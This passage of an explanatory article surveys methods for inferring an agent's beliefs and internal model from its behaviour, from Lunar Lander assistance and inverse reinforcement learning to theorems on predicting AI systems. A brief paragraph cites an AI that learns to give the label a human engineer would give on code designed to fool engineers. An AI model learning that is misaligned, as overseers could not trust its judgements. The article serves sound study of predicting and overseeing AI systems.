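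The inferred models were more accurate when there were more targets and when the confusion was the same everywhere. Assuming that the internal model resembled the real dynamics also helped when the confusion was uniform, but the effect varied when it differed from cell to cell. That makes sense, since a prior towards reality helps less when the agent's beliefs are far from reality.

In another simulation, the user steered a moving point to a target with arrow keys. The keys changed the point's speed, but the user acted as if the keys set it directly, with no inertia, so the point tended to swing back and forth around the target or fly out of bounds. The method correctly inferred that the user ignored inertia. Reddy and colleagues took the idea from a study of people's intuitions about projectiles, which are closer to a pre-Newtonian theory than to Newton's.

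### Landing on the moon

The researchers gave these simulated users their false beliefs. To test whether the method works on people, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The method had nine goals to work with, one for each possible landing site. Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and some played the assisted rounds first.

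The participants knew what they were supposed to do. In the unassisted rounds, they rated their agreement with "I understood how to complete the task" at 6.42 out of 7 on average. But they often crashed and seemed to play as if gravity were weaker than it was. The method found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game with smaller forces.

The assistance program used this result to work out, whenever a player pressed a key, what would have happened next in the slower game. It then took the real action that came closest to that. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "I didn't crash" rose only from 1.17 to 3.00, so the assistance was still far from perfect.

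Reddy and colleagues say that these improvements give them confidence in the internal model, which they can't check directly in a person. The improvements are reasonable but indirect evidence. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help players whatever they believed about gravity. Comparing the assistance with another way of slowing the spacecraft would have tested this.

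Even if the slower game describes how people play, they may not believe the real game is that slow. A player who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft is falling, but can't press the keys quickly enough, might leave the same record as one who thinks it is falling slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real ones are too hard to calculate with. Bob could predict such a player's next move from the slower game, but he would be wrong to expect her to say that the spacecraft falls slowly.

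The goal assumed to be known may also be wrong. The study's rewards penalized speed, tilting and moving away from the landing site, as well as crashing. If a player didn't mind tilting, the method would have to attribute her tilted flight to a false belief about the controls or to random error.

### Estimating beliefs and desires together

Bob may know neither what Alice wants nor how she thinks the world works. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can in principle learn from such cases, but not knowing the rewards usually makes it too hard to find the right internal model. They recommend first learning the internal model from tasks with known goals, then using it to infer unknown goals.

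They tested this on the grid with users who had the buttons mixed up. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that users knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong rewards. It inferred accurate ones when it used the internal model from the first stage. A rival method that estimated the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

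In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) estimate an agent's desires and beliefs together and track how the two depend on each other. In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. A noodle shop is closed, but he may not know that. He may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café, or he may have taken the long route to avoid a doughnut shop that would have tempted him. If he was sure the noodle shop was open, his route makes most sense if he loves noodles. If he knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much he likes them. An observer therefore needs a probability for each combination of desires and beliefs, rather than a separate estimate of each.

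Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words. Many wrote that the person had mistakenly expected the noodle shop to be open. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above the avoidance of temptation. In another experiment, participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had seen him go to the café twice before. Since a false belief could not explain his choice, they had to explain it by what he wanted, and they rated the avoidance of temptation highest.

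Neuroscientists have a similar problem with laboratory animals, which can't say what they want or expect. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) describe a method that estimates an agent's rewards and internal model together. (They call inferring only the internal model "inverse optimal control", a name that Rawat and Rust use for a tradition in control theory closely related to inverse reinforcement learning.) Their simulated animal moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears, and presses a button to open one. Coloured signals give it an unreliable clue about whether a box contains food. The animal is wrong about some of the probabilities. For instance, it thinks that food appears in an empty box with probability 0.2 at each step, when the true figure is 0.15.

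A single habit of this animal could have several explanations. Suppose it always waits three steps before trying a box it has just emptied. Suppose also, leaving aside the colours and the chance that new food disappears again, that it presses as soon as the food it expects is worth more than the effort. It might believe that food returns with probability 0.15 at each step, and treat the effort of a press as equal to 0.3 of the food's value. Its credence that the box contains food would then be 0.28 after two steps and 0.39 after three. But it would also wait three steps if it believed that food returns with probability 0.2 and treated the effort as equal to 0.4 of the food's value. The coloured signals help distinguish these explanations because they change the animal's credence while the effort of a press stays the same.

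*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to smooth movement. The agent sees a firefly blink once and must then steer to where it was, judging its own motion from the pattern of the ground moving past. The observer can't see the agent's perceptual errors, so the method averages over what the agent might have perceived. Kwon and colleagues call such an agent "rational but not optimal" because it does what is best according to its internal model, even if that model is wrong.

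Wu and colleagues report that their method recovers both the rewards and the internal model. Kwon and colleagues also get estimates that closely match the true values, using about 500 fireflies. But both teams tested their methods on simulated agents, which they had built to act sensibly on a mistaken internal model. The methods also assume that the observer knows the general form of the agent's rewards and beliefs and has only a limited set of numbers to estimate. An animal may not act sensibly on its internal model, and its rewards and beliefs may not have the assumed form.

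### A lamp beside the cheese

A lamp and some cheese are in the left corner of a room, and the right corner is empty. Alice walks to the left. She may want the cheese and think it is on the left, or she may want to read and think the lamp is on the left. If the thing she wants is worth 1 to her and she is certain where it is, she goes left with probability 0.95 under either explanation. Bob could watch her do this 100 times without learning which explanation is true.

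Someone can separate the two explanations by moving the lamp to the right-hand corner while Alice watches. She should still go left if she wants the cheese, but go right if she wants the lamp. If Bob thought the explanations equally likely, seeing her go left raises his probability that she wants the cheese from 0.5 to 0.95.

Bob can tell what Alice wants from the direction she goes only if she has seen the lamp move. Otherwise she will go left whether she wants the cheese or the lamp, as in a false-belief task, and Bob will have to wait to see whether she eats the cheese or looks around for the lamp.

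This test separates only these two explanations. If Alice goes left after seeing someone carry the lamp away, Bob could still insist that she wants to read, but thinks that lamp was broken and a better one is behind the cheese. No single walk can rule out every combination of a strange belief and a suitable desire. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone interpreting another person faces this difficulty, because the interpreter can't learn the person's beliefs and desires independently of each other. His answer was a principle of charity, which is to start by assuming that most of what the person believes is true.

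The problem gets worse if Bob also doubts the choice rule. An Alice who hates cheese and always does what she expects to like least would behave like an Alice who loves cheese and does what she expects to like best. Moving the lamp won't help Bob tell them apart, because they make the same choices in every situation. The cheese-hating explanation also isn't much more complicated, since it only reverses both the goal and the choice rule.

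Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem is general. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites their result for the claims that many pairs of a reward and a way of planning can explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough in general to find the true pair. Any method that relies only on behaviour therefore needs strong assumptions about how people's goals lead to what they do.

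Ordinary observers make such assumptions. Bob never seriously considers that Alice always does what she likes least, because he knows from his own case, and from what people say, that people mostly try to get what they want. The result shows that he couldn't have learned this from their movements alone. He can still be confident about Alice's belief if he knows her goal from another source, as he does throughout the cheese example, and has good reason to trust his choice rule.

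### Rational expectations and known rewards

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, using models of how people make choices over time. Rawat and Rust show that these models lead to the same softmax and soft Bellman equations as inverse reinforcement learning. They also survey proofs about *identification*, which is whether unlimited observations of behaviour would uniquely determine the agent's rewards and beliefs.

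Without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goals. In one example, Bob, the observer, sets the reward for each of Alice's acts equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. If Alice turns left with probability 0.917, he gives turning left a reward of −0.09 and turning right a reward of −2.49. The softmax rule then reproduces her behaviour perfectly. But these rewards don't depend on where the cheese is, so Bob can't use them to predict what she would do if someone moved it.

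One common remedy is to fix the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story had a reward of zero and measured all other rewards relative to that. If the dynamics and the discount factor are also known, behaviour then determines the remaining rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

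Another remedy is to watch the same agent in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. To learn Alice's rewards, an observer has to change what her actions bring about, for example by moving the lamp, just as an observer in the reverse problem has to change her goals to learn her internal model.

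To infer rewards in these ways, the observer has to know what the agent believes. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so they can estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. Unlike Davidson's charity, which allows for some mistakes, this assumption allows for none. An economist who applied it to the empty corner would have to conclude that Alice likes the corner. Some newer methods don't model the dynamics and work directly from records of what people did and what happened next. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume rational expectations, though less explicitly.

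They also describe cases where researchers know the reward and so can drop the assumption. A professional tennis player serving wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave winning a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0. By also making some assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, they could estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They found that the servers played less well than they could have, and argue that distorted beliefs explain why.

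This is the same kind of inference as Bob's in the corridor, and it also depends on getting the goal right. If a player were saving energy for the next game, or trying out a serve for later in the match, the researchers might mistake her wider goal for a false belief about the current game. A reward of 1 for winning the game is a sensible simplification, but even if it explained her serves, that wouldn't show that she cared about nothing else.

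Rawat and Rust say relatively little work has yet examined whether people choose badly because they have false beliefs or because they can't work out the best choice. Some researchers have studied one of these causes using tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions work from 2023 that used such tasks to estimate people's precision or their beliefs about the dynamics, and an earlier study that estimated people's skill in a driving task, taking as given that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

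Known rewards can also reveal an AI system's internal model. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores a point when it cures a patient. A hidden cause determines which treatment works. An experimenter varies the probability α of one cause and observes which treatment the agent chooses. If the agent chooses optimally, it switches treatments at the value of α where it expects them to do equally well.

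Suppose treatment A works only for the first cause, which has probability α, and treatment B works only for the other. The agent thinks that A cures a fraction *a* of patients with the first cause, and that B cures a fraction *b* of patients with the other. It switches treatments when α × *a* = (1 − α) × *b*. If it switches at α = 0.4, then *a* is 1.5 times *b*.

That gives the experimenter only the ratio of the two estimates. The agent might think the shares are 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 0.4. To find out which, the experimenter could add a treatment that the agent knows will cure a fixed share of patients whatever the cause. If the agent is indifferent between that treatment and A when the fixed share is 0.36 and α is 0.4, then a must be 0.9 and b 0.6.

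## How far inferred beliefs predict behaviour in new situations

Alice always turns left, into a corridor with a lamp in it. Bob knows that she wants the cheese, not the lamp, but she may believe either that the cheese is on the left or that it is by the lamp. Dennett tests an attributed belief by whether it predicts what the agent does. As long as the lamp stays where it is, both beliefs predict that Alice will turn left.

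Then someone moves the lamp to the right-hand corridor, where Alice can see it from the junction. With a credence of 0.9 and a precision of 3, she turns left with probability 0.917 if she believes the cheese is on the left, and 0.083 if she believes it is by the lamp. If Bob thought the two beliefs equally likely to begin with, he still does after watching her turn left a thousand times before the lamp moved. He therefore gives a left turn a probability of 0.5, as he would if he had never seen her. He learns more about which belief she holds from one turn after the move than from the thousand before it.

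Psychologists have the same problem with rats. Edward Tolman's laboratory used a maze shaped like a plus sign, with food in the east or west arm. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of this research, distinguishes learning where the food is from learning which way to turn. A rat that always starts in the south arm and finds food in the east arm turns right whichever it has learned. *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy* describes a test to tell which. The rats train from one arm until they make six correct choices in a row, then start from the opposite arm. A rat that has learned the place enters the same arm as before, while a rat that has learned the turn enters the one across from it.

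### What the observer can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much an observer can predict about an agent's choices after a change of this kind. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that fits their assumptions.

They describe the agent's internal model as a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables, a rule that sets each variable according to its causes, and probabilities for the unobserved causes. To predict the effect of intervening on a variable, one replaces its rule with the chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

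They make three main assumptions:

- The agent takes the act with the highest expected utility according to her internal model.
- For every act open to her, the observer knows how often each combination of circumstances and utility follows. (She must therefore have tried all of them at some point.)
- Her internal model gives the same frequencies, so she is right about what her acts do in the environment where he has watched her. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*.

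These assumptions exclude most of the false beliefs in the earlier examples, such as Alice's confidence in the empty corner. The only thing Bob doesn't know is what Alice thinks would happen if something else changed.

An agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if the observer can rule out at least one act, because some other act is better under every internal model that fits what he has seen. She is *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all her acts but one. When she has only two acts, the two definitions are equivalent.

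The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues covers a change that fixes a variable at a particular value. The observer starts with the occasions on which the variable had that value anyway. Fixing it would have made no difference on those occasions, so he can rely on their outcomes. He knows nothing about how the other occasions would have gone. To find out whether act A rules out act B, he assumes that A would have failed on all of them and that B would have succeeded. If A still does better, the agent won't choose B. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent has no further information when she chooses, the condition is

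P(success and value | A) > P(success and value | B) + 1 − P(value | B)

Conversely, the theorem shows that if no act passes this test against B, the observer cannot rule out B as the agent's best act, however he analyses the same data.

For example, suppose the cheese is on the left on 70 per cent of days and on the right on the rest, and the lamp is always beside it. Alice always goes to the lamp and finds the cheese. One morning Bob places the lamp before anyone has put out the cheese, and Alice knows this. If she thinks the person who hides the cheese uses the lamp to mark it, Bob's lamp is no evidence of where the cheese will be, so she goes left because the cheese is usually there. If she thinks this person looks for the lamp and puts the cheese next to it, she follows the lamp.

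If Bob puts the lamp on the left, she goes left under either model. The theorem gives the same result, since 0.7 is greater than 0 + 0.3. If he puts it on the right, neither act passes the test against the other, and he can't predict her. So the same past behaviour lets Bob predict her after one change but not after the other.

Under this condition, when the agent's acts don't affect how often the variable takes the value in question, the observer can't rule anything out unless the variable took that value on more than half of the occasions he watched. His guarantees therefore cover only changes that make an already common circumstance universal.

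### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1. Whether a treatment works depends partly on the patient's blood pressure, which is also 0 or 1, and partly on the patient's type. The five types are equally common, and neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is.

The table shows which treatments lead to a good outcome for each type. The last two columns give two internal models of what would happen if the patients also took a drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

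| Type | Usual blood pressure | What works normally | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Without the drug, models A and B make all the same predictions. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, so an AI with either model chooses treatment 1. With the drug, the expected utilities of treatments 0 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.8 under model A, so an AI with that model still chooses treatment 1. Under model B they are 0.8 and 0.4, so an AI with that model switches to treatment 0.

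The models have to agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 works for both, so its expected utility with the drug is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works only for type 4, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data it could be from −1 to 1, so the observer has learned something, but he can't say which treatment the AI will choose.

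A blood pressure of 1 is so rare here that no pattern of outcomes could have made the observer sure which treatment the AI would choose. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of patients had it, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1 would then have an expected utility of at least 0.8 with the drug, and treatment 0 at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

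### Weaker assumptions

Real agents aren't perfectly grounded, and an observer may not know exactly what will change, so Bellot and colleagues repeat the example with weaker assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if there is a positive number in one of the columns below.

| What the observer can assume | Least possible advantage of treatment 1 | Least possible advantage of treatment 0 |
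|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a close substitute for the recorded outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure is 1 in 90 per cent of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

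Bellot and colleagues estimated the figures in the second row by random sampling, which can miss the worst cases. The exact figures are −0.6 and −0.9. In the third row, the AI has its own idea of health, under which at least 90 per cent of the recorded good outcomes are good. If the observer knew nothing about how the AI's idea of health related to the recorded one, both figures would be −1.

The last row holds for any data. If the agent knows only that a variable will behave differently, and neither she nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any act. In the row above, both know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, so the observer can infer something about the AI's choice.

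Bellot and colleagues also allow for an agent who overlooks small differences in expected utility. The observer then has to show that one act's expected utility exceeds another's by more than the agent might overlook.

The third row matters for Bob because he relies on knowing Alice's goal, and he may have identified it correctly only for the maze he has watched. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if all its training labels are right, it may learn to give either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels differ on code designed to fool engineers. To extrapolate safely, an observer needs to know both that the goal will stay the same in the new situation and which belief goes with it.

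### Perceived fairness and harm

Some of an agent's beliefs are about things that nobody could observe in any environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair. By the definition they use, a decision is fair to a man if he would have done equally well as a member of another group, for example as a woman. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so grounding doesn't restrict what the AI believes about whether its decisions are fair.

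If 60 per cent of the men given a treatment do well, the AI may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well had they been women. The imagined rate minus the actual rate is therefore between −0.6 and 0.4. Whatever the data, this range has a width of 1 and includes 0, so an observer can never conclude from the AI's behaviour that it thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is close to fair.

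Bellot and colleagues say in their introduction that behaviour doesn't reveal an AI's view of harm either, but their theorem shows that it does reveal limits on how much harm the AI thinks it does. An observer still can't learn the exact amount. They count a decision as harming someone if she would have been better off under a default decision. Suppose the default treatment works for 90 per cent of patients and the AI chooses one that works for 60 per cent. If the AI is grounded, it must believe that its choice leaves at least 30 per cent of patients worse off. It can't believe that more than 40 per cent are worse off, because the other 60 per cent do well.

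### Recovering a model from many goals

The same three researchers, working with David Abel, got a much more positive result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which shows how to recover a model of an environment from an agent that can achieve many different goals in it. Bob can explain anything Alice does in pursuit of one goal by attributing a strange enough belief to her, but here a single model has to account for her choices across many goals.

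Suppose a lever sometimes releases a piece of cheese, and Bob wants to know how often Alice thinks it does. He asks her to achieve either of these:

- clap, then pull the lever 20 times and get cheese at most *k* times
- stamp, then pull the lever 20 times and get cheese more than *k* times

She has to commit at the start, so by clapping or stamping she shows which result she thinks is more likely. Bob repeats the request with *k* going from 0 to 20. If she thinks the lever works with probability 0.3, she gives "at most five" a probability of 0.42 and "at most six" a probability of 0.61, so she stamps until *k* reaches 6 and then claps. Bob divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.3. He can do the same for every possible result of every act in every state.

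This resembles how Bob found Alice's credence by varying the effort a path required, but he no longer needs to know how she weighs cheese against effort, because every goal either succeeds or fails.

Alice doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume that her chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If *p* is the true probability and *n* is the *depth* of the goals, meaning the number of steps that have to happen in order, then the error in the estimate is at most

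√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Twenty pulls give a depth of 41, because each pull counts as two steps and the clap or stamp as one. If *p* is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 with 20 pulls and 0.04 with 200. Even if Alice succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent, 200 pulls keep the error to at most 0.10, since nobody could do that well at such long tasks without a fairly accurate model. But the method can miss rare events. With 200 pulls and δ at 0.2, a true probability of 0.01 might be estimated as low as 0.002 or as high as 0.018.

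The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, in which Alice can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. She must see the current state in full, never choose at random, and have goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if she pursues only goals that her next act must achieve, her choices don't constrain any of these probabilities.

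As stated, the theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that Alice succeeds in the real world. But Bob wants to know her beliefs, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that if he assumes instead that she does well *by the standards of her own model*, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. If the lever works 30 per cent of the time but she thinks it works 60 per cent of the time, she will start clapping at 12 instead of 6. Bob must then assume that she has a model and mostly acts on it, whereas the original theorem requires only that she is competent, which he could measure.

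### How well the recovery works

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. The models improved even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ. Doing well on average seems to be enough for recovering an accurate model, at least in a small environment.

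*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything. For random choices, δ has to be less than one half. An agent who tossed a coin between clapping and stamping, and then did her best, would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though her choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

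*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has related results for agents who do well only on average, again with random choices and incomplete information. But it adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that her goals never test. If none of Alice's goals depends on whether the lever is red or green, Bob won't find out whether she has noticed the colour.

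### New goals and new mazes

Bob can recover Alice's whole model of the maze and still be unable to say what she will do when someone moves the lamp, because the model that Richens and colleagues recover contains only the probable results of each of her actions in each state. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, which gives their observer this information from the start. Their limits apply to what remains uncertain even with it.

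Watching an agent pursue new goals in a familiar environment can't reveal everything it believes about how the other parts of the environment affect one another, and those beliefs can matter in a new environment. In the example where the lamp is always beside the cheese, Alice can achieve any goal in the unchanged maze without knowing whether the cheese follows the lamp or the lamp follows the cheese. She needs to know this only when someone interferes with the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

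The distinction between the two depends on what the agent can do. If Alice could carry the lamp herself before anyone put out the cheese, what happened to the cheese afterwards would result from one of her own acts. Bob could then find out what she expects by giving her goals that involve moving the lamp.

### Which observations help

If Alice can't move the lamp, Bob can watch her in mazes where someone else has moved it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that adapts well to enough different changes must have learned a causal model of the environment. According to *Math for AI safety*, if such an agent is always optimal, its behaviour exactly determines the causal relationships among all the variables that influence its utility, along with their probabilities.

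A few changed environments can also help, even if none exactly matches the one in which Bob wants to predict behaviour. Suppose a new clinic will fix both the diet and the blood pressure of its patients, with blood pressure set to 1, and the AI is grounded in a clinic that fixes only diet in the same way. Bob can then use every patient there whose blood pressure happens to be 1. In the original clinic, he could use only those who happened to have both the right blood pressure and the right diet. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits get tighter as the agent becomes grounded in more such environments.

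Knowledge of causes helps the observer predict the AI's choice even without seeing new behaviour. For instance, he may know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery among patients of the same age, and that the AI knows this too. Patients whose blood pressure is already 1 then show what would happen to others of the same age if the drug brought theirs to 1. This narrows the range of possible advantages of treatment 1, but it may not settle which treatment the AI will choose.

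Bob could also ask Alice where she would expect the cheese to be if he moved the lamp. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a method by Ambuehl and Huang in which people give probabilities for the results of every possible intervention on a set of variables. The researchers then check whether a single causal model, or a weighted average of several, could have produced the answers. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because an AI may not act as it says it would.

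*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how well models' answers match their actions. It covers nine language models and 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, each model answered 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief in each case, expressed as a single number, and used that number to predict the other answers.

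For the most capable models, this number ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also predicted decisions when the researchers tested an area and a kind of wording that they had not used to fit their method. Weaker models were much less predictable, especially in these new settings. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability seems to work well in cases like these.

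However, these new decisions concern the same unknown fact and leave the connections between facts unchanged. A model that is consistent about whether a patient has kidney disease might still hold either of two causal accounts of how a drug would affect her. Every decision was also a single choice between two options, so the results provide little evidence about long plans.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a language model's belief can change while it reasons. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. An observer usually predicted a decision better from an answer given after the same reasoning than from one given after different reasoning about the same case. Likewise, if Alice has thought about the lamp overnight,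 Bob should be careful about using what she believed yesterday to predict what she will do today.
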